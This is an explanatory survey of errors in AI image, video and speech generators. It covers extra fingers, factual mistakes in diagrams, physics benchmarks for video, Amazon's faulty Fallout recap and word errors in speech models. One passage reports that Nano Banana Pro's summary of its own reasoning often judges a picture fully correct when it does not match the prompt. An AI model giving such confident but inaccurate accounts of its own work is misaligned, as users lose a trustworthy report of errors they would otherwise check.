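Developers increasingly train models on other models' output, as with the FLUX pictures used for NExT-OMNI. Aithal and colleagues tested an extreme version, in which each new model learned only from samples generated by the previous one. In the test with the grid of peaks, each model's blends became training data for the next, which then produced more blends between the peaks. By the 20th generation the 25 peaks had almost merged into one. The share of impossible shape pictures also grew rapidly from its initial 5%.

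They then used the variance measure to remove suspicious samples before each round. This slowed the decline more than removing the same number at random, for both the grid and the shapes. It also helped with handwritten digits, where they generated 65,000 images per round and kept 60,000.

Few developers would discard all their real data, and the paper cites other work in which keeping it prevented this kind of collapse. Generated data can even help if bad images are filtered out well enough. Bhosale and colleagues started with 90,000 pictures of playing cards, generated 15,000 more in each round and added only the valid ones. They retrained the model from scratch each time, using their own method for reducing smoothness. The error rate fell from 7.98% in the first round to 1.07% in the sixth. A program can check playing cards against exact rules, but no such rules exist for most photographs.

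### Other explanations for extra fingers

Before the Carnegie Mellon study, one common explanation for extra fingers was that hands in ordinary photographs are small and often partly hidden. In the hands experiment, the model drew extra fingers even though it was trained only on large, clear hands, which is good evidence that this can't be the whole explanation. Hidden fingers could still make the problem worse in a model trained on pictures from the web.

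Another explanation is that hands are complex, with many joints and possible poses. Fu, Zhou and colleagues offer some support for this in *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2025). They trained models on simple shapes, on computer-generated scenes with mugs, apples and clocks, and on hands. With the slowest generation method, which took 1,000 steps, the number of objects or fingers was wrong in 0.6% of the pictures of shapes, 5.0% of the scenes and 10.8% of the hands. However, they had only about 5,000 pictures of hands to train on, compared with 30,000 for each of the other sets, so a shortage of data may explain part of the difference.

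They also found that more steps don't always help. With a faster method, going from 25 to 100 steps reduced counting errors for shapes from 3.5% to 2.3%, but raised them for hands from 13.0% to 14.6%. The image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium showed a similar trend. Part of the rise came from having more hands to count, because the extra steps made hands look cleaner and the share too deformed to count fell from 18.1% to 10.6%. Among the hands that could be counted, the number of fingers was no more accurate, with an error rate of 15.8% at 25 steps and 16.3% at 100.

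Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, propose a different mechanism. They studied networks that update each pixel using only the pixels around it. Late in generation, this neighbourhood shrinks to less than about five pixels across. Three separate parts of the picture can then each become a trouser leg, because nothing in the calculation depends on the total number of legs.

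They turned this idea into a formula that needs no training except to set the neighbourhood size at each stage. Given the same starting noise, it predicted the pictures that small trained networks would produce. The median r², a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, was between 0.94 and 0.96 for the best match on each of four datasets. The formula also predicted some of the three-legged trousers. For a network with attention layers, which connect distant parts of a picture, the median r² fell to 0.77. Many larger generators have such layers, so the theory probably explains less of what they do.

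Both mechanisms involve errors in the learned score, and both could occur. Kamb and Ganguli's mechanism explains an extra limb more naturally, since it doesn't require identifying two kinds of picture that the model might have blended. But it can't explain a stray 1.5 in a list of single numbers, which have no neighbouring pixels.

A perfect score would not be a simple solution either, because a model that fits its training pictures exactly can only copy them. Aithal and colleagues avoided this in their control because they knew the distribution their numbers came from, which nobody knows for photographs. In *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, Chen (2025) worked out for simple cases how a smoothed score leads to new points between the training examples. The smoothing that lets a model draw new hands may therefore also cause it to draw impossible ones. *Mitigating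 Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) notes that not all mode interpolation produces hallucinations, since people can use it deliberately to combine features that never appeared together in training.

### From small models to large ones

The evidence for mode interpolation is strong for the toy datasets but weaker for hands. Bhosale and colleagues found that errors in the learned score accounted for only 44% of the variation in the rate of faulty hands. Their training method, which discourages smooth scores, reduced faulty hands from 23.3% to 5.2% in a model that works directly on pixels, but only from 19.7% to 16.5% in one that works on compressed images, as Stable Diffusion does.

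Sobieski and colleagues tried their correction on Stable Diffusion XL, a much larger model trained on varied pictures. They looked for a prompt that often produced bad hands, and three people judged 64 images. The share of faulty images fell from 77.1% to 53.1%. They could repair individual pictures by adjusting the settings, but no single setting worked for all of them. They suggest that a high value of their measure might mean an extra finger in one picture and a complicated background in another.

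Neither study included a current commercial generator, and companies rarely publish enough detail for researchers to measure the score. The score explanation also doesn't directly apply to generators that build a picture piece by piece. Hands have improved as models and training sets have grown, which fits mode interpolation but fits the other explanations just as well, because larger datasets contain more clear images of hands and larger networks can handle more complex anatomy.

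### Clean pictures with wrong facts

A picture can look normal and still be wrong. A diagram of methane may have perfect lighting and no stray marks but show five hydrogen atoms instead of four. A viewer who doesn't know the chemistry could easily accept it.

In *Evaluating Image Hallucination in Text-to-Image Generation with Question-Answering*, Lim, Choi and Shim created I-HallA, a test for such errors. Ten graduate students collected 200 prompts, half on science and half on history, from five textbooks. They also collected a correct picture for each prompt, mostly from the same books. The language model GPT-4o then wrote five multiple-choice questions per prompt, and the students reviewed them. For methane, one question asks how many hydrogen atoms are attached to the central atom. To score a generated picture, GPT-4o answers the questions based on the picture, and the score is the share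 of answers that match the facts.

| Pictures | Science | History | All five right, science | All five right, history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 0.309 | 0.533 | 0.030 | 0.117 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.398 | 0.579 | 0.077 | 0.110 |
| DALL-E 3 | 0.661 | 0.666 | 0.227 | 0.133 |
| Real reference pictures | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.517 | 0.533 |

DALL-E 3, an OpenAI model from 2023, was the best of the five generators tested, but its pictures yielded all five correct answers for fewer than a quarter of the science prompts. Real pictures did so only about half the time, so the questions or GPT-4o's reading of the pictures must often have been at fault. The gap between generated and real pictures is therefore more informative than the scores themselves.

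The scores probably make the generators look worse than they usually are. For each prompt and model, the students generated ten images and kept the one with the most obvious factual error, and the scores appear to be for those images. The questions also drew on an analysis of DALL-E 3's mistakes, which would tend to lower that model's score in particular, though it still came first. Lim and colleagues report a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-4o's scores and those of 53 people, but the comparison covered only ten images.

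Specialist subjects have had less attention. In their 2025 survey, Chen and colleagues found relatively little research on errors of specialist knowledge in generated images, and they point out that standard measures of picture quality miss small factual mistakes. (Invented tumours, a medical example linked to unbalanced training data, come up in a later section.)

### Image generators in 2026

Image generators draw hands much better than they used to, although nobody appears to have published a rate of finger errors for the commercial models of 2026. *Best AI Image Models 2026* (Rebules, 2026) reports that broken anatomy and gibberish text were becoming less common among the best models, based on a test in which 13 production professionals compared leading generators. Everypixel, which offers image generation itself, ran the test, but the conclusion matches most people's experience.

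Image generators still get hands wrong when the user needs a specific pose. *SesaHand* (2026) compared four commercial models that received a three-dimensional outline of a hand and instructions to draw a matching one. GPT-4o and Google's Nano Banana Pro produced realistic hands that didn't match the outline. The comparison was informal, and two of the four models were already old.

Deformed hands are hard to count because people disagree about which hands are deformed. In *ArtifactLens* (2026), a study of automatic fault detection, deformed hands were the most common type of fault. Ten people checked 600 images for them and disagreed about hands that were small, blurred or partly hidden, and about a robot whose hands were deformed but not human.

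Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) give figures for lettering and facts in *GenOlympiad*, using 801 prompts that they expected to be especially hard. One asks for a sheet of paper with 12 rhyming lines that all end in "-ation", and another gives a chemical structure as a line of code and asks for the diagram. Their strict score is the percentage of graded pictures that meet every requirement. The table shows some of the results.

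| System | Lettering | Scientific and other symbols | World knowledge | All nine categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, writing code | 65.4 | 45.5 | 27.5 | 40.5 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 with rewritten prompts | 62.2 | 30.4 | 17.8 | 33.0 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 41.5 | 25.6 | 10.5 | 23.9 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 30.4 | 20.5 | 6.8 | 14.9 |
| FLUX.2 dev | 1.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 3.5 |

These scores don't measure how often the models fail at everyday requests. OpenAI's earlier GPT-Image-2 scored 74.6% on GenExam, an easier test based on school and university subjects, but only 10.2 on the new test. Successive OpenAI image models improved on the hard prompts, from 5.2 for the first to 14.9 for GPT-Image-2.5. Hu and colleagues left out pictures that their grading program couldn't read reliably.

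In the second row of the table, a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote the prompts, and the same image generator's score more than doubled. The largest gain was on tasks that require a calculation, such as drawing 23 dice that add up to 131, where the score rose from 6.5 to 55.8. Much of the difficulty was therefore in working out what to draw. However, the strict score for spatial reasoning fell from 18.4 to 12.5.

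GPT-6 Astra, a language model, did best by writing a program that draws the picture. A program can place 12 lines of text exactly, though the resulting pictures were less attractive. Astra's lead in world knowledge is harder to interpret, because some of those prompts require current information, such as today's air quality, and the coding models had internet access.

Some generators now check their own work. Nano Banana Pro writes a summary of its reasoning with each picture, including whether the picture matches the prompt. According to *Banana100* (2026), a study of repeated image copying, it occasionally reports a mismatch and tries again, but much more often it gives a fully confident assessment, even when the picture does not match the prompt at all. Users who rely on that assessment could miss errors they might otherwise have looked for. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6*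 (2026) reported that the company's tools were producing 4 billion images a week. Even if only one in a thousand contained a convincing factual error, that would be 4 million such images a week.

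## Video generators tested on physical events

A video generator has to get both the individual pictures and the order of events right. It can draw a glass, a table and a puddle convincingly and still show the puddle forming before the glass tips over. Since 2025, several research groups have tested generators on simple physical events such as falling balls and toppling dominoes. The best systems now follow written requests closely, but they still often get the physics wrong.

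### Why video is harder than still images

A five-second clip at 24 frames a second has 120 frames, and the contents of the scene have to be consistent across all of them. Hidden objects make this especially difficult. When a ball rolls behind a box, no pixel shows where it is, so the model has to predict its position and speed until it reappears. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026), a paper on training video generators, points out that the usual design has no separate place for those predictions, because the same internal values describe both how a scene looks and how it moves.

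Training does little to correct this, because it rewards a clip for resembling real footage and, as with small lettering, a local mistake hardly affects the average error. A ball 40 pixels wide covers about 0.14% of a frame of 1,280 by 720 pixels, so sending it the wrong way adds little to the error if the carpet and sofa look right. The prior can even override what the input video clearly shows. In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) report that the generator Lumiere, given a video of a red pool table, immediately turned the table green, the more common colour.

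Researchers disagree about whether a model can learn physics from video alone. Optimists argue that it can't predict the next frame well without learning that things fall. Sceptics reply that a model trained only on video can't try things out, as a child does with toys, so it struggles to tell a cause from something that merely tends to come first.

### The design of Physics-IQ

Motamed and colleagues filmed 66 experiments with real objects. In one, a rubber duck interrupts a row of dominoes, and in others a kettlebell or a piece of paper falls onto a pillow. They filmed each experiment twice with three fixed cameras, producing 396 eight-second videos.

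The first three seconds of each video are the input, and the last five are the answer. The researchers chose the dividing frame, called the switch frame, by hand so that it shows the setup but not the outcome. In the domino experiment, the switch frame shows the first domino tipping but not yet touching the second. Models that accept video received up to three seconds of it, and the others received only the switch frame. All but one model also received a written description that didn't reveal the outcome.

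A program then marked the pixels that changed between frames in the real and generated videos and compared the two:

overlap = area with movement in both videos / area with movement in either video

It calculated this for where things moved, for where and when they moved, and for where and how much they moved. It also measured the average squared difference between the pixels, which penalises errors such as a change of colour. The final score combines these measures:

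score = average of (model's overlap / second take's overlap) − (model's pixel error − second take's pixel error)

A model earns the top score, 100, if its video matches the first take of an experiment as closely as the second real take does. Two real takes are never identical, since dominoes, for example, never fall in exactly the same way twice. Even when only location was compared, the overlap between two takes averaged just 0.678.

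| Model | Input | Score |
|---|---|---|
| VideoPoet | Video | 29.5 |
| Lumiere | Video | 23.0 |
| Runway Gen 3 | One frame | 22.8 |
| VideoPoet | One frame | 20.3 |
| Lumiere | One frame | 19.0 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | One frame | 14.8 |
| Pika 1.0 | One frame | 13.0 |
| Sora | One frame | 10.0 |

VideoPoet and Lumiere both did better when given video than when given a single frame, presumably because a single frame doesn't show how fast something is moving. None of the models had mastered any of the test's five areas, which were solid objects, fluids, light, heat and magnetism. They were better at predicting where things move than when. VideoPoet could generate video of paint being smeared on glass, and Runway could generate red liquid being poured over a rubber duck, but the two failed on a ball falling into a crate and a knife cutting a tangerine.

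Motamed and colleagues acknowledge that these measures are indirect. The measures compare a clip with one recorded outcome, not with a law of physics, and a cut or a moving camera lowers the score even if the objects behave correctly. Sora often added cuts despite instructions to keep the camera still, so its score probably understates how accurately it depicts physical events.

### A match and a glass of water

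In one experiment, a real burning match goes out when it is lowered into a glass of water. In Runway Gen 3's version, a candle appears from nowhere when the flame touches the water, and the match lights it.

Every frame is sharp and realistic, and only the sequence is impossible. Motamed and colleagues see the candle as a sign of some understanding, because it at least suits the scene. A simpler explanation is that the training videos contained many more matches lighting candles than matches going into water. Someone who watches the whole clip should notice the defect when the candle appears, but someone who sees only the last frame would have no reason to doubt it, because it could pass for an ordinary photograph of someone lighting a candle.

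### Everyday actions in VideoPhy-2

In *VideoPhy-2*, Bansal, Peng and colleagues (2025) used human judges instead of reference recordings. They gave seven generators written requests for videos of everyday actions, mostly sports. Three people rated how well each video matched the request. In a separate task, three people who were not shown the request rated how physically plausible the video was. A video succeeded if it averaged about 4 out of 5 or better on both ratings.

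The best model, Wan 2.1, succeeded 32.6% of the time. Sora succeeded 23.3% of the time, though on only 60 videos. On a harder set of actions, such as backflips and pole vaults, Wan 2.1's rate fell to 21.9%. CogVideoX-5B scored zero on the harder set, but only because the researchers had filled that set with actions on which it always failed.

The judges also checked each video against specific physical rules. The videos broke rules about the conservation of momentum and mass about 40% of the time, but rules about reflection and buoyancy less than 20% of the time. In one of Wan's clips, a rock speeds up as it rolls uphill. In a clip from the commercial generator Ray2, a golf ball stays still after the club hits it.

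### The tests of 2026

In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) audited the original test, with two of its creators as advisers. They found that 34.8% of the written descriptions were unclear or wrong and 29.8% of the videos contained movement unrelated to the physical effect. They corrected both and changed the scoring so that every video and every measure counts equally. These changes reordered the models considerably. Of the six newer systems they tested, Grok Imagine Video came first with 34.8 and Sora 2 came fifth with 26.5. These scores use a different scale from VideoPoet's 29.5 and can't be compared with it.

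The audit also showed how much a score can depend on the prompt. When asked for a rubber duck sitting still on a table, Wan 2.2 added a hand that interfered with the duck. When a new prompt stated that the scene contained only what the prompt described, nothing disturbed the duck. Better prompts raised Sora 2's score from 15.7 to 26.5, largely because the camera moved less.

Sora 2 scored 40.6 with the old prompts in October 2025, compared with 15.7 in April 2026. The October figure comes from a single run and the cause of the drop is unclear, but the difference is far larger than the normal variation between runs. A customer who checked the service in October could easily have had the wrong idea of it by April.

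In *PVBench*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used vision software to estimate the position, size and speed of objects in generated videos, and checked most of the results against physical laws. They wrote 600 scenes, about 30% of which involve robots. The table shows scores out of 100 for videos made from text alone.

| Model | Following the request | Visual quality | Geometry | Materials, light and heat | Movement and persistence | Forces and conservation laws |
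|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | 92.2 | 68.4 | 52.2 | 47.2 | 55.6 | 30.0 |
| MiniMax H3 | 88.0 | 55.4 | 52.6 | 30.8 | 51.5 | 25.3 |
| Wan 2.2 | 73.1 | 68.1 | 49.2 | 18.1 | 52.9 | 20.5 |
| LingBot-Video | 72.8 | 58.0 | 42.8 | 28.9 | 51.1 | 22.5 |
| Wan 2.1 | 64.8 | 63.4 | 50.6 | 16.4 | 55.3 | 24.8 |
| SANA-Video 2.0 | 55.1 | 58.2 | 47.0 | 27.4 | 52.2 | 18.7 |

A score of 30 doesn't mean that 30% of the videos were correct. The researchers set the thresholds for each measure by hand, so part of the difference between columns may come from stricter thresholds. But the weakness in collisions and forces agrees with what the judges found in VideoPhy-2. Giving the models a starting picture didn't solve the problem. With one, Seedance scored 29.0 for forces and conservation laws, and MiniMax H3 fell to 20.1.

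Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, found a neat way to avoid needing real distances or speeds. If someone throws a ball at 45 degrees with speed v, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, its greatest height and its range are:

height = v²/4g and range = v²/g

The height is therefore always a quarter of the range, whatever the speed, and a program can measure both in pixels. The 40 tasks use relationships like this one. For example, two pendulums of the same length should swing in time even if one weight is heavier. Over 1,280 videos, the best of eight models scored 57.76 out of 100. Up to 15 points are for keeping the scene consistent, which a video can do even if its physics is wrong.

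### Realistic looks and correct physics

Motamed and colleagues also measured realism. They showed the AI model Gemini 1.5 Pro pairs of real and generated videos and asked it to pick out the generated one. It was right only 55.6% of the time for Sora's videos, barely better than guessing, although Sora had the lowest physics score. Across the eight models, the correlation between realism and physics was −0.46, which was not statistically significant. With so few models, a correlation had to be stronger than about 0.7 to be significant, so this result can't rule out a moderate link in either direction.

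Bansal and colleagues compared individual videos, which gives better evidence. They found a correlation of 0.09 between physical plausibility and a standard measure of visual appeal, so attractive videos were hardly more plausible than unattractive ones.

The PVBench scores also suggest that visual quality is a poor guide to how well a system handles forces. Across the six systems in the table, the rank correlation between the two is only 0.14. The rank correlation between following the request and handling forces is 0.77, so the more capable systems do tend to handle forces better, even if their videos look no better. However, Wan 2.2 scores lower on forces than its predecessor, although its videos look better and follow requests more closely. Six systems are too few for firm conclusions.

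*Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) describes a test that scores videos by asking questions about them. Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3 scored 0.95 and 0.98 out of 1 on questions about objects, but only 0.69 and 0.68 on physics. A viewer who checks only that the requested objects are in the video will miss many of the physics errors.

Asking an AI model to check the physics may not help much. When Chen and colleagues had one score the videos directly, it gave full marks 73.7% of the time, and its scores had a correlation of 0.14 with people's scores. The scores based on measurements had a correlation of 0.84 with people's scores.

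### Scale, data and the newest scores

Motamed and colleagues expected physical understanding to improve as developers trained models on larger and more varied collections of video. The best score on the original Physics-IQ scale has since risen from 29.5 to 62.64. *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (2026) reports the higher score, from a competition held in 2025. The winning method explored several possible versions of each video and used a second model, trained to predict how scenes develop, to steer towards the more plausible ones. At least part of the gain therefore came from this search rather than from a generator that was better at simulating physics.

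Larger models also score higher. On the revised scale, the 16-billion-parameter version of Nvidia's Cosmos 3 scores 37.3 when it starts from one frame, and the 64-billion-parameter version scores 42.7. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* reports a similar gain from changing the design of the smaller version, which was given a separate set of internal values to forecast the scene and trained to keep that forecast close to what really happened. This added only 0.45% to the parameters and raised the score to 43.56, slightly above the larger version's. The score reached 52.06 when the model could see a few seconds of video and the program picked the most promising of ten unfinished attempts.

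The same paper reports scores of 51.2 and 55.1 from another test, but the model in that test had trained on the central camera's view of the same experiments it then had to predict from the sides. Those scores are useful for comparing designs but are weak evidence of how well the model would perform in new situations.

The evidence that better data helps is weaker. When the researchers fine-tuned a version of Wan on a collection rich in physical events, robots and simulations, without changing its design, its score barely changed. However, they tested only one small model, and far more data might have had an effect. Generated videos are getting closer to real ones on these tests, but the best still score well below what a second real recording would. Seedance, a leading commercial system, scored only 30.0 for forces.

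### Amazon's recap of Fallout

The best-known case of people relying on faulty AI-made video has little to do with physics. In November 2025, Amazon began testing AI-made series recaps on Prime Video in the United States, according to Advanced Television's *Prime Video scraps inaccurate Fallout AI recap* (2025). Alston (2025) explains in *Prime Video Pulls AI Show Recaps After Fans Spot Fallout Errors* that the AI system picked out key plot points and presented them with clips from the show and an artificial voiceover. The footage was real, and the errors that viewers reported were in the narration.

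The recap of the first season of *Fallout* placed the show's flashbacks in the 1950s, but Gizmodo reported that they take place in 2077. The recap also misdescribed the end of the season. According to Thurrott, the narrator claimed that the bounty hunter Cooper Howard gives the heroine, Lucy, a choice to "die or join him".

Amazon removed the recap on Friday 12 December. TheWrap's *Amazon Puts Error-Riddled AI ‘Fallout’ Recap Back in the Vault* notes that this was shortly before the second season began on 17 December. Alston and Thurrott report that Amazon also withdrew its AI recaps of other series.

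The wrong date may be another case of a prior filling in missing information. *Fallout* gives its version of 2077 the clothes, cars and music of the 1950s, so a system that dated scenes by their appearance could easily pick the wrong century. Amazon has not confirmed this explanation.

The demonstrated harm is small. Amazon published a false summary of its own series and had to withdraw it, and some viewers may have started the new season with the wrong idea of the plot. Fans caught the mistakes because they already knew the story, but the people who needed a recap were the least likely to notice them.

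### Robots and lessons

Errors in physics could do more damage in robotics, where developers use video generators as simulated worlds for training and planning. If a robot learns to push a cup from generated clips in which the cup starts to slide just before the gripper touches it, the robot might learn to stop too early. A robot that plans by comparing generated videos of possible actions could choose one that works only in the video.

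Gao and colleagues warn that such errors may make plans unreliable, and Chen and colleagues argue that the errors limit the use of generated video for robots and simulation. Both teams found errors in videos but did not test robots, so they have not shown that the errors caused any robot to fail. To show that, someone would have to train similar robots with and without the faulty clips and compare them on real tasks. Developers can test a robot on real objects before they put it to work, which should expose the worst mistakes.

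Rarer errors might persist, particularly in cluttered places. Chen and colleagues grouped scenes with robots, hidden objects, clutter or a moving camera, and compared them with simpler ones. For videos made from text, five of the six systems had lower physics scores in the difficult scenes, by about 7% on average, while Seedance's score was about 5% higher. A real kitchen or warehouse would usually have several of these complications at once.

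The danger in teaching has also only been predicted so far. It resembles the problem with the recap, because students watch a demonstration to learn something they don't yet know. If a generated video showed a ball thrown at 45 degrees rising to a third of its range instead of a quarter, most of the class wouldn't notice the error.

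## Speech generators that add, drop or repeat words

In the *Fallout* recap, an artificial voice gave viewers wrong information about the plot. Speech generators can also misread a correct script by leaving out a sentence, repeating a phrase or adding words. Listeners who can't see the script may not notice, because the voice usually sounds just as fluent when the words are wrong.

### OpenAI's voice mode

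OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a safety report on the model behind ChatGPT's voice mode, describes rare cases in testing when the model unintentionally imitated the user's voice. In one published clip, it shouts "No!" and then continues the sentence in a voice like the tester's. OpenAI linked some cases to short, often inaudible messages, which users produce when they cough or talk in a noisy place such as a car.

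GPT-4o uses one neural network for incoming and outgoing sound, and generates each piece of output as a continuation of what came before. If the user's message breaks off, the model could plausibly continue the message instead of answering it. OpenAI reports the link with short messages but doesn't confirm this explanation.

The company trained the model to use preset voices and added a separate program that ends the conversation if the voice doesn't match the chosen one. In internal tests, the program caught every meaningful change of voice. About 4% of its alarms in English and 5% in other languages were false. It checks only the voice, so it would miss a wrong word spoken in the chosen voice.

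OpenAI's *ChatGPT Release Notes* for 7 June 2025 list a different fault, "unintended sounds resembling ads, gibberish, or background music". The company called these hallucinations rare, but said they had persisted after an upgrade and that it was still looking for the cause. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's voice is now more natural and can consistently translate conversations* mentions a user who heard an advert in the middle of a conversation, although OpenAI did not serve any. The model may have learned to produce these sounds from podcasts and broadcasts, which often contain adverts and music, but OpenAI has not said which recordings it used for training.

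In July 2026 OpenAI introduced new voice models that listen and speak at the same time. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026), the previous version waited for silence before it answered, so it could mistake a pause or background noise for the end of a message. The new models don't divide a conversation into separate messages, which might prevent some of the faults caused by cutting messages short.

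No published figure confirms this. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) gives scores for the models' responses to sensitive subjects such as self-harm, but none for stray sounds, wrong words or accidental imitation. More than 150 million people a week use ChatGPT's voice and dictation features, so even a rare fault could affect many of them.

### From text to sound

Many speech generators work like language models, except that their tokens represent short pieces of sound. Zhou, Turbitt and colleagues (2026) built one such generator for their experiments in *AlignDPO*. An encoder reduces each second of its audio from 24,000 measurements of the sound wave to 40 tokens, so at 150 words a minute an average word takes about 16 tokens.

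The model estimates a probability for every possible next token:

p(next sound token | text, sound tokens so far)

The program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats this until it picks a token that marks the end. A decoder then turns the sequence into sound.

This design doesn't explicitly record which word the model has reached, so the model has to work that out through attention, the calculation that decides how much each earlier token affects the next prediction. It runs many of these calculations in parallel, in units called heads. In Zhou and colleagues' model, only three of the 336 heads moved steadily through the text from left to right, keeping it matched to the sound. This match is called alignment. The model drops words if the heads that track the text jump ahead, and it may repeat or invent a phrase if they stall or go back.

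One mistake can lead to others, because each token a speech model produces becomes part of the input for the next. *Experience-Calibrated Contrastive Decoding for Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based Text-to-Speech* (2026) proposes that errors begin when the text has too little influence compared with the sound generated so far. It estimates that influence by removing the text and measuring how much the model's predictions change. The estimate is rough, because a model trained to read text may behave oddly without any.

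The model's uncertainty is not a reliable warning sign of errors either. *Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based TTS Models via Distribution Alignment Using GFlowNets* (2025) reports that uncertainty was high when a model skipped characters in complicated repetitions, but fell during some other errors. Listeners may then miss the mistake, because the decoder does not receive the script and can turn the tokens for a wrong word into clear speech.

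### Long scripts and short sentences

The usual measure of these mistakes is the word error rate:

word error rate = (substituted + dropped + added words) / words in the script

The word error rate can exceed 100% because a system can add any number of words. To measure it, researchers normally run speech-recognition software on the generated audio and compare the transcript with the script.

Wang, Durmuş and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Long-form Text-to-Speech*, tested three openly available speech generators on 144 scripts from customer-support calls. Each generator read every script ten times, with different random choices each time. They defined a skip as a run of at least ten dropped words, and a hallucination as a run of at least 20 substituted or added words. The table shows average word error rates.

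| Model | Scripts under 500 words | Longest scripts | Longest scripts, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS, 0.6 billion parameters | 2.7% | 16.6% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3-TTS, 1.7 billion parameters | 2.6% | 29.9% | 2.8% |
| VoxCPM2 | 2.8% | 18.1% | 15.9% |

The longest scripts had at least 1,500 words for the Qwen models and 1,300 for VoxCPM2. At an error rate of 16.6%, a reading of a 1,500-word script would contain about 250 errors. Results varied a lot between attempts. With the smaller Qwen model, 146 of the 1,440 readings contained a skip or a hallucination, and the worst of the ten readings of a long script had an error rate of 35.2% on average. The larger Qwen model did worse on long scripts.

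The repair method monitors the heads that track the text. If they pass over some of the text too quickly or stay in one place too long, the program goes back to where the trouble began and tries again with new random choices, forcing the heads to move steadily until they are past that point. For both Qwen models, this removed nearly all the extra errors in long scripts, which is strong evidence that poor alignment caused them. For VoxCPM2, the share of the longest readings with a skip or hallucination fell only from 70% to 57%, so that model must have some other weakness as well. The researchers, who developed the method themselves, were all employees or interns of Argmax, which funded the work.

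The researchers also tested voice cloning, where a generator imitates a voice from a sample. Surprisingly, the share of readings with a word error rate above 30% rose from 5% for samples shorter than 15 seconds to 26% for samples of about two minutes. Sometimes the voice changed to a different speaker's for a few seconds. A similarity score for the whole clip mostly missed this because it averaged over the correct parts, so they scored eight-second stretches separately.

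Short sentences can go wrong too, at least in small models. Zhou and colleagues tested their 530-million-parameter model on 706 English sentences. Software that compared each recording with its text flagged 29.75% of the recordings for skipped, repeated or invented words.

To reduce the errors, they had the model read each training text 20 to 30 times and used a program to pick out a good reading and a bad one. They then trained the model to prefer the good reading, with a penalty if its attention did not move steadily through the text. The flagged share fell to 11.33%, compared with 15.01% for the same training without the penalty. Stricter alignment was not always better, as the software still flagged 28.61% when they instead applied a heavier penalty during ordinary training.

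These rates are too high. People checked 160 of the recordings and found that about half the flags were false alarms. The software was especially likely to flag rare words by mistake. The checkers confirmed errors in 24 of 53 recordings from the original model, 10 of 53 after the training without the penalty and 5 of 53 after the full method. The sample probably contained more faulty recordings than usual, since 24 of 53 is well above the share that the software flagged, but the results still support the ranking of the three versions.

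Wang, Du and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Alibaba took a similar approach in *Eliminating Stability Hallucinations in LLM-Based TTS Models via Attention Guidance*. They added an alignment score to the training of the speech model CosyVoice2 to reduce repeated and omitted speech.

### Cleaning a noisy recording

Speech enhancement uses AI to clean up a voice recording, for example by removing traffic noise or an echo. Predictive systems estimate the clean sound directly from the noisy sound, and in heavy noise they often remove part of the speech along with the noise. Generative systems produce a new recording, using the noisy one as a guide.

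*Reducing Linguistic Hallucination in LM-Based Speech Enhancement via Noise-Invariant Acoustic-Semantic Distillation* (Wang, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes generative systems built around a language model. An encoder converts noisy speech into numbers, the language model predicts tokens for clean speech, and a decoder turns them into sound. If noise has covered a word, the language model can supply a likely one, so the listener hears a clear word where the original had only noise.

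The researchers mixed 913 audiobook recordings with noise and ran several enhancement systems on them. In the harder test, the power of the noise ranged from about a third to about three times that of the speech. Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, had a word error rate of 12.0% on the noisy recordings and 33.6% after a system called UniSE enhanced them. Yet the enhancement raised an automatic quality score from 1.47 to 3.40, above the 3.08 for the original clean recordings.

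The team's own generative system did less damage, reducing the error rate to 7.13% with almost the same quality score, 3.38. The team had trained the system's encoder to produce, from noisy speech, the numbers that other encoders produced from the clean version, which covered both the sound and the meaning of the words. In a comparison of the team's own versions, the word error rate was 7.71% with this training and 26.2% without it. Both versions had a quality score of 3.19, so the score did not reflect the more than threefold difference in word errors.

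These figures depend on speech-recognition software, which may not recognize the same words as a person. De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026), in *Too Good to Be True*, therefore asked 20 people to transcribe recordings before and after enhancement. They used 30 files with moderate to heavy noise, and each person transcribed three per condition. A program calculated the quality score in the table, and higher scores are better.

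| Recording | Words people got right | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean original | 95.1% | 4.59 |
| Noisy | 85.6% | 1.91 |
| Enhanced by the best predictive system | 81.2% | 2.80 |
| Enhanced by a generative system, SGMSE+ | 69.0% | 3.46 |

People understood the noisy recordings better than any of the enhanced ones. Of the five systems tested, the generative one had the best quality score and the worst word accuracy. The experiment was small and the systems were trained on a single dataset, but the result is a good reason to keep the original recording whenever the exact words matter.

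De Oliveira and colleagues also found that some recognisers do better than people. Parakeet, which both text-to-speech teams used to calculate word error rates, got 95.0% of the words right in the noisy recordings. Recognisers use context to guess unclear words, so they may recover a slurred word that a listener would miss. The word error rates for generated speech could therefore understate how many words people would miss.

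### Good scores for wrong words

Many automatic quality scores come from models trained to predict how people would rate a recording. These models have no script to compare the recording with, so they mostly measure how natural and free of noise it sounds. In an extreme case, *Are These Even Words?* (2025) had a model generate complete gibberish, which consistently scored well.

Human ratings can have the same weakness. *Interspeech 2025 URGENT Speech Enhancement Challenge* (Saijo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which listeners rated the overall quality of English recordings without hearing the originals. They gave the highest average rating, 3.69 out of 5, to a purely generative system. The predictive system that won on all measures combined got 3.24. Saijo and colleagues point out that listeners could hardly penalise wrong words under these conditions, and they recommend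 a new kind of listening test that takes content into account.

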